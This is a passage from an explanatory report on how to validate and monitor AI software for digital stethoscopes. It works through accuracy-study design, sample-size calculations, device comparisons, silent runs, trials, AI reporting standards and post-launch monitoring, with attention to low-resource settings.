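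*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar order for software that helps doctors choose heart rhythm drugs. Sound analysis also needs a device study because the stethoscope is part of the measurement. The manufacturer should supply the first four items, and many hospitals can rely on the same randomised trial.

### Intended use, version and threshold

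The intended use in the FDA file for Tyto's wheeze detector is a good start. It specifies the patients, the stethoscope and the one sound the software detects, but not what should happen after each possible result.

A fuller statement for a heart tool might read: "GPs use the tool on breathless patients over 60. A positive result leads to a blood test and a scan. A negative result changes nothing. After two failed recordings, the GP decides without the tool." Researchers then know which patients to enrol, which reference test to use and which error does the most harm.

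The developer should then lock the model and the threshold, as Saito and colleagues did for their aortic stenosis tool. The developer should also lock the stethoscope's firmware, the phone app and the filter setting, since a change in any of them can alter the sound that reaches the model.

### The accuracy study

Researchers should invite every eligible patient in turn, at sites that supplied no training data. The staff who would use the tool in practice should make the recordings. Clinicians should examine the same patients and write down their findings before they see the tool's result. Every patient should then have the reference test, whatever the tool or the clinician found, and failed recordings should stay in the analysis.

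Testing at new sites matters because performance usually drops there. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data.

Researchers can save money by giving the reference test only to the people the tool flags and a small random sample of the rest, but this makes the estimate of sensitivity much less precise. Suppose 140 of 3,500 people have valve disease, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 798 people and misses 14 cases among the other 2,702. Scanning everyone flagged and a random tenth of the rest takes about 1,070 scans instead of 3,500. But the researchers can expect to find only one or two of the missed cases, and each one they find counts as ten in the estimate. Finding none would put the estimated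 sensitivity at 100%, and finding three would put it at 81%.

Enrolling people who are already due a scan is one way to keep costs down. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Eko Digital Auscultation For Structural Heart Murmur (FLEAT STUDY)* does this with adults and defines in advance which heart faults count. However, a tool meant for general practice needs to be tested on patients from general practice.

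### How many patients

The number of people with the disease limits how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 after rounding up. If 4% of patients have the disease, the researchers must recruit 139 / 0.04 = 3,475 people. Specificity needs no extra recruits, because more than 3,300 people without the disease would fix it to within about 1.5 points.

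A precise estimate does not necessarily show that a tool is good enough. The last two rows of the table give the numbers needed for an 80% chance that the lower confidence limit exceeds a set minimum, assuming a true sensitivity of 90%.

| Aim | People with the disease | People to recruit at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 35 | 875 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 139 | 3,475 |
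| Sensitivity to within 5 points at each of four sites | 556 | 13,900 |
| Show that sensitivity is above 80% | 108 | 2,700 |
| Show that sensitivity is above 85% | 363 | 9,075 |

These are numbers of patients, not recordings. If each patient has four recordings and the correlation between their results is 0.5, researchers must divide the number of recordings by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 to get the effective sample size. For example, 139 abnormal recordings from 35 patients are equivalent to about 56 independent recordings.

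A study needs many more cases if it must also estimate sensitivity precisely within subgroups. With 139 cases split evenly between men and women, it can estimate sensitivity in each sex to within about 7 percentage points. If the cases are split evenly across four sites, each site has about 35 and the margin is 10 points. If people with severe obesity make up a tenth of the cases, that group has only 14 and the margin is about 16 points. Combinations such as older women with obesity at one site would have almost no cases.

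Each patient counts toward an age band, a sex, a body-size group and a site at once, so the researchers do not have to add these requirements together. The smallest important group determines the size of the study. Getting 35 cases in people with severe obesity would take 8,750 recruits if the researchers enrolled more people from every group. Recruiting about 525 extra people with severe obesity instead would supply the missing 21 cases and bring the total to 4,000 recruits. The researchers would then have to weight the overall result to correct for the extra recruits. Getting enough cases in younger age bands is harder because the disease is rarer there. If only 1% of people in their fifties have the disease, 35 cases would take 3,500 people from that age band alone.

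A buyer could require an observed sensitivity of at least 80% in every subgroup. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has only about a 2% chance of falling short in a group with 35 cases, but across a dozen such groups the chance of at least one failure is roughly 20%. A low result is therefore a reason to recruit more people from that group before rejecting the tool. Tyto's plan for future updates includes separate results by age, sex and type of user, but it sets no pass mark for them and leaves out body size.

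The comparison with clinicians needs fewer cases because each patient serves as their own control. If 20% of cases are found only by the tool, 5% are found only by the clinician, and the two agree on the rest, about 85 people with the disease would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Rancier and colleagues had 13.

### The device study

Engineers should first test a new stethoscope in the laboratory by playing the same sounds into it and a comparison device. *StethAid* compared four digital stethoscopes in this way. The StethAid device resembled the Littmann 3200 and the Thinklabs One below 150 hertz, but was closer to the Eko CORE between 100 and 1,000 hertz, a range that includes fine crackles, at around 650 hertz. A laboratory test can reveal such differences cheaply, but it can't reproduce the contact between a sensor and a patient's skin.

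Stethoscopes can differ enough for clinicians to hear the difference. In *Comparison of Auscultation Quality Using Contemporary Digital Stethoscopes*, clinicians listened to 25 patients with two devices. The odds of hearing a murmur with the 3M Littmann CORE were 0.32 times those with the Eko DUO (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.50). At that ratio, clinicians who heard a murmur half the time with the Eko would hear it about a quarter of the time with the Littmann. Only one patient had valve disease, so the study can't show which device led to more correct diagnoses.

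Comparing devices on different patients gives ambiguous results. *iMedic* reports that a model trained on stethoscope recordings scored 87.3% on stethoscope recordings but 77.8% on phone recordings. Part of that drop may come from the phone recordings being harder, since even a model trained only on phone recordings scored 80.4% on them. Training on both devices, with a method that makes the model less sensitive to their differences, raised the phone score to 86.9%. Tyto's update plan has a similar weakness, because the company would test a new stethoscope on stored recordings from that stethoscope's own users.

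A better study records each patient on both devices. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* used coughs that several devices had often captured at the same moment. Two stethoscopes can't occupy the same spot on a chest, so the operator has to use them one after the other:

1. The operator marks the chest positions on the skin.
2. A computer assigns the order of the devices at random, because a child may become restless or a patient may cough and clear a crackle.
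3. The operator records every position with both devices within a few minutes, then repeats the old device.
4. The locked model analyses all the recordings, and the researchers compare its answers with the reference standard.

The repeat recording shows how often the result changes when the device stays the same. If two recordings from the old device give different results in 8% of patients, and recordings from the old and new devices give different results in 10%, most of the differences between the devices' results come from placement, breathing or noise.

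The buyer and manufacturer must also agree on an acceptable loss. If the true accuracy is equal, the number of people with the finding needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = 7.85 × D / m²

where D is the share of them who get different results on the two devices and m is the margin. With D at 10% and a margin of 5 points, the study needs 314 people with the finding. A margin of 10 points needs only 79. The Melbourne study of two stethoscopes had five children with crackles.

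The researchers can recruit these people from specialist clinics, because the study measures a change within each patient rather than accuracy in the general population. They should include patients with faint murmurs or crackles, which a less sensitive device is most likely to miss. They should also make a similar comparison in people without the finding, because a noisier sensor can raise the false alarm rate.

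### The silent run

In a silent run, a hospital tests the tool on its own patients but hides the results from the people treating them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service, in which software analysed X-rays without showing radiologists the results. The team used the findings to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

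A silent run takes more work for stethoscope software than for X-ray software, which can run in the background on images the hospital takes anyway. Somebody has to make the stethoscope recordings, but doing so also shows how many minutes each one takes and how often recording fails in a noisy room.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the software's answers against what was wrong with the patients at the site. There are still no formal guidelines, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing some.

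A silent run of 500 patients would be enough for practical checks. At 4% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the tool should flag about 23% of people with a usable recording, though the figure would usually vary by chance between 19% and 27%. If the tool flags 35%, the site may have more disease or the tool may raise more false alarms there, and scans of the flagged patients would show which. But only about 20 of the 500 patients would have the disease, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be plus or minus 13 percentage points, and the silent run couldn't replace the accuracy study.

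The hospital also needs a safety rule. If the hidden result suggests severe aortic stenosis, a clinician outside the treating team should review the recording soon afterwards and recall the patient if necessary.

### A trial where the seller claims a benefit

A company needs a randomised trial if it promises earlier diagnosis, fewer admissions or fewer antibiotic prescriptions, but not if it claims only that its software can recognise crackles.

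The trial should define its patients in a way that does not depend on who used the tool. In general practice, researchers could count everyone whose appointment record shows new breathlessness, whether or not a clinician used the stethoscope. This would reduce the dilution that affected TRICORDER's main result and avoid the selection that affected its more favourable one. Both groups should also have the same access to scans.

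Suppose scans confirm heart disease within six months in 6% of breathless patients under usual care, and the tool is meant to raise this to 9%. A trial needs about 1,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the researchers randomise whole practices, they need more, because patients of the same practice resemble each other. With 60 patients per practice and the within-practice correlation of 0.01 that Kelshiker and colleagues assumed for TRICORDER, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.01 = 1.59, to about 32 practices in each group. A trial of this size could show earlier diagnosis but would probably be too small to show fewer deaths.

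### Different demands for different uses

The same tool can be good enough for one job and unsafe for another. The table gives worked criteria for four uses. The accuracy figures are examples that just meet each criterion at the assumed prevalence.

| Use | Share with the condition | Criterion | Sensitivity / specificity that meets it | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a clinician to listen again | 10% | At least one prompt in three is right | 70% / 85% | False alarm |
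| Choosing whom to scan | 4% | At least one scan in five finds disease | 80% / 87% | False alarm |
| Ruling disease out | 10% | At most 1% of people with a negative result have the disease | 93% / 80% | Missed case |
| Monitoring a child with symptoms at home | 30% | At most 5% of negative results are wrong | 89% / 95% | Missed case |

Responding to a prompt to listen again takes a minute, and if the software misses a finding, the clinician can still rely on their own examination. The main danger is that clinicians stop responding because most prompts are wrong. Expert listeners are an adequate reference standard for this use. Eko's EFAST would comfortably meet the criterion in adults if its sensitivity in adults is close to its overall sensitivity. In children, it would fail even with perfect sensitivity, because at its specificity of 76%, 1,000 children would produce 100 correct prompts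 and 216 wrong ones.

When doctors use a tool to find extra people to scan, each false alarm takes an appointment that another patient could have had. The example in the table leads to about 157 scans per 1,000 people, so a clinic must also check that it can provide that many. The Japanese aortic stenosis tool would pass, because about 24% of the people it flags have the disease. At this prevalence, only 13% of the people flagged by Eko's tool for reduced ejection fraction would have the condition. Severe disease needs its own minimum sensitivity, because a tool can have good average sensitivity and still miss severe cases. If doctors start to cancel scans after negative results, they are using the tool to rule disease out, and it has to meet the stricter criterion.

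For ruling disease out, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity should meet the criterion, because the main estimate may be too high by chance. At 10% prevalence, the Japanese tool's estimated sensitivity of 92.9% would leave 0.9% of people with a negative result undiagnosed. At its lower limit of 86.4%, the share would be 1.7%, so the tool doesn't meet the criterion. If a tool's true sensitivity is 97%, a study would need about 260 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 93%. Patients whose recordings fail must go on to the next test, because a failed recording can't rule out disease.

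At home, a missed wheeze matters most when it leads a parent to delay seeking care. At the prevalence in the table, 16% of negative results from Tyto's detector would be wrong, three times the limit. False alarms matter more when the child is well. At 95% specificity, a family that makes 20 recordings a year when the child is well would get about one false alarm. Whatever the tool's accuracy, the instructions should tell parents to seek help for danger signs even after a negative result, and a study should check that parents do so.

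### What the reporting and appraisal standards cover

Published standards can help a buyer read the evidence, but they set no minimum accuracy. Kachmar and colleagues distinguish reporting guidelines from appraisal tools. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose, so a poor study can still meet them in full. Appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results.

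STARD-AI, published in 2025, is the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies of AI. According to Kachmar and colleagues, it covers where the data came from, how the researchers divided them, which model version they used, and how they turned its output into a diagnostic decision. Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, add labelling, processing, external evaluation and fairness. Lung sound studies often fail to meet even the older version, STARD 2015, which calls for a table comparing the tool's results with those of the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies did not report enough numbers to reconstruct this table.

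DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of a tool with real patients. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers must state the intended users, the current standard practice and the tool's place in the care pathway.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials. These include the algorithm's version, the handling of poor recordings, the skill users need and an analysis of errors. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general guideline, so authors now have to combine the new core list with the older AI items.

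The main appraisal tool for accuracy studies is QUADAS-3, which was published in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question. They then judge each accuracy estimate for risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the tool under test, the definition of the disease and the analysis. With QUADAS-2, they made one judgement per study. Judging each estimate separately suits heart sound studies because the Tromsø network's AUC varied so much with the definition of valve disease. A companion tool, QUADAS-C, covers comparisons such as software against clinicians. Kachmar and colleagues found no final version of QUADAS-AI by 30 September 2026, so reviewers who claim to have used it need to explain what they actually used.

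None of these standards is specific to sound. Kachmar and colleagues point out that general medical instruments do not name the image settings and units of analysis that matter in dentistry, and auscultation has a similar gap. A buyer should ask for these details as well:

- the stethoscope model, firmware, filter setting and sampling rate
- the chest positions, and the rule for combining them into one result per patient
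- who made the recordings, and how many attempts they had
- background noise, crying, and recordings made through clothing
- the minimum length of a wheeze, and the definitions of other sounds
- whether a case of valve disease needed an audible murmur
- the results with and without the ECG, if the tool uses both

### Monitoring after launch

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how medical AI performs or how hospitals oversee it after development. Few monitored tools in live use, and most of the evidence came from radiology and from high-income settings. The paper concluded that monitoring was more useful when tied to corrective action. The limits below come from simple statistics, and a clinic should adjust them to its own results.

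The example clinic records 400 patients a month, 10% of its recordings fail, and prevalence and accuracy are the same as in the silent run. The first three limits are three standard deviations from the expected value.

| Measure | Expected | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recordings per month | 40 of 400 | More than 58 |
| Alarms per month | 82 of 360 | Fewer than 58 or more than 106 |
| Confirmed share of alarms per quarter | 16% | Below 9% or above 23% |
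| Missed cases in a yearly sample of 300 negatives | 1 or 2 | 5 or more |

A rise in failed recordings may be due to a worn sensor or new staff. If alarms double while the share confirmed by follow-up tests halves, the tool is probably raising more false alarms. That share is meaningful only if most flagged patients have the follow-up test, so the clinic must also count the alarms that nobody investigated. TRICORDER's protocol included reports to practices on positive results, referrals and treatment every six months, which is too infrequent to catch a fault quickly.

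The clinic needs the sample of negatives because the only sign that a tool has become less sensitive may be that it gives fewer positive results. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the expected number of missed cases in the sample would rise from about 1.6 to 6, and the clinic would have about a three in four chance of reaching the limit of five. It would probably not notice a fall to 80%. An expert can check the negatives for lung sounds by replaying the recordings, but checking for silent valve disease requires a scan, so a small clinic may have to pool its sample with those of other clinics.

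Clinicians' responses to the tool's results are also worth recording. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists acceptance, rejection and overrides among the evidence available when a person reviews each result. If a tool raises many false alarms and a clinician never overrides it, the clinician may have stopped checking its results by ear.

After every update, the clinic or manufacturer should run the new version on a stored set of recordings with known answers, and compare the results patient by patient. The developer must not train on that set. An update to the phone app or stethoscope can change the sound before it reaches the model. Tests on stored recordings can't detect this, so those updates need a small repeat of the device study.

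### Where clinicians and scanners are scarce

These requirements could delay tools in the places that need them most. Ahmed and colleagues report that pneumonia kills an estimated 800,000 children under five each year, more than half of them in five low- and middle-income countries. Where nobody is trained to use a stethoscope, an imperfect tool might be better than no auscultation, but a clinic without an ultrasound machine can't test that by scanning 3,475 people.

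But sick children still receive care without the tool. Ahmed and colleagues also report that the WHO guidelines have cut deaths among sick children by 30% to 40% where health workers applied them well. Following the guidelines also means giving some children antibiotics they don't need. A tool that persuades a health worker to withhold treatment puts the reduction in deaths at risk, so it needs strong evidence.

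False alarms also do more harm where follow-up is scarce. Kelshiker and colleagues report that even in Britain, only 10% of patients referred for suspected heart failure complete the diagnostic pathway on time. More referrals could lengthen the wait.

Sharing the work can shorten the delay. Six clinics that each enrolled 25 patients a week would complete the main accuracy study in about 23 weeks, and other countries with similar patients could use the result. Tuberculosis programmes already share this kind of work for software that reads chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent platform that compares products on the same images, mostly from low- and middle-income countries. The WHO then recommends a short local study to set the threshold, and programmes check the software again after substantial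 updates. The WHO accepted evidence of low to moderate certainty for this software, but limited its recommendation to people aged 15 or over and requires a laboratory test to confirm the disease.

Childhood pneumonia has no confirmatory test as good as the one for tuberculosis, and Nguyen and colleagues list stethoscope analysis among methods that mostly still need independent validation. The tuberculosis example therefore supports a faster route only for some uses. A clinic could reasonably start by using a tool to refer extra children for assessment, provided the tool has passed the accuracy and device studies and a silent run, and somebody monitors it. Even then, a false alarm may mean that a family spends a day travelling and loses that day's wages. Using a normal result to withhold antibiotics should wait for a randomised trial in the children concerned.
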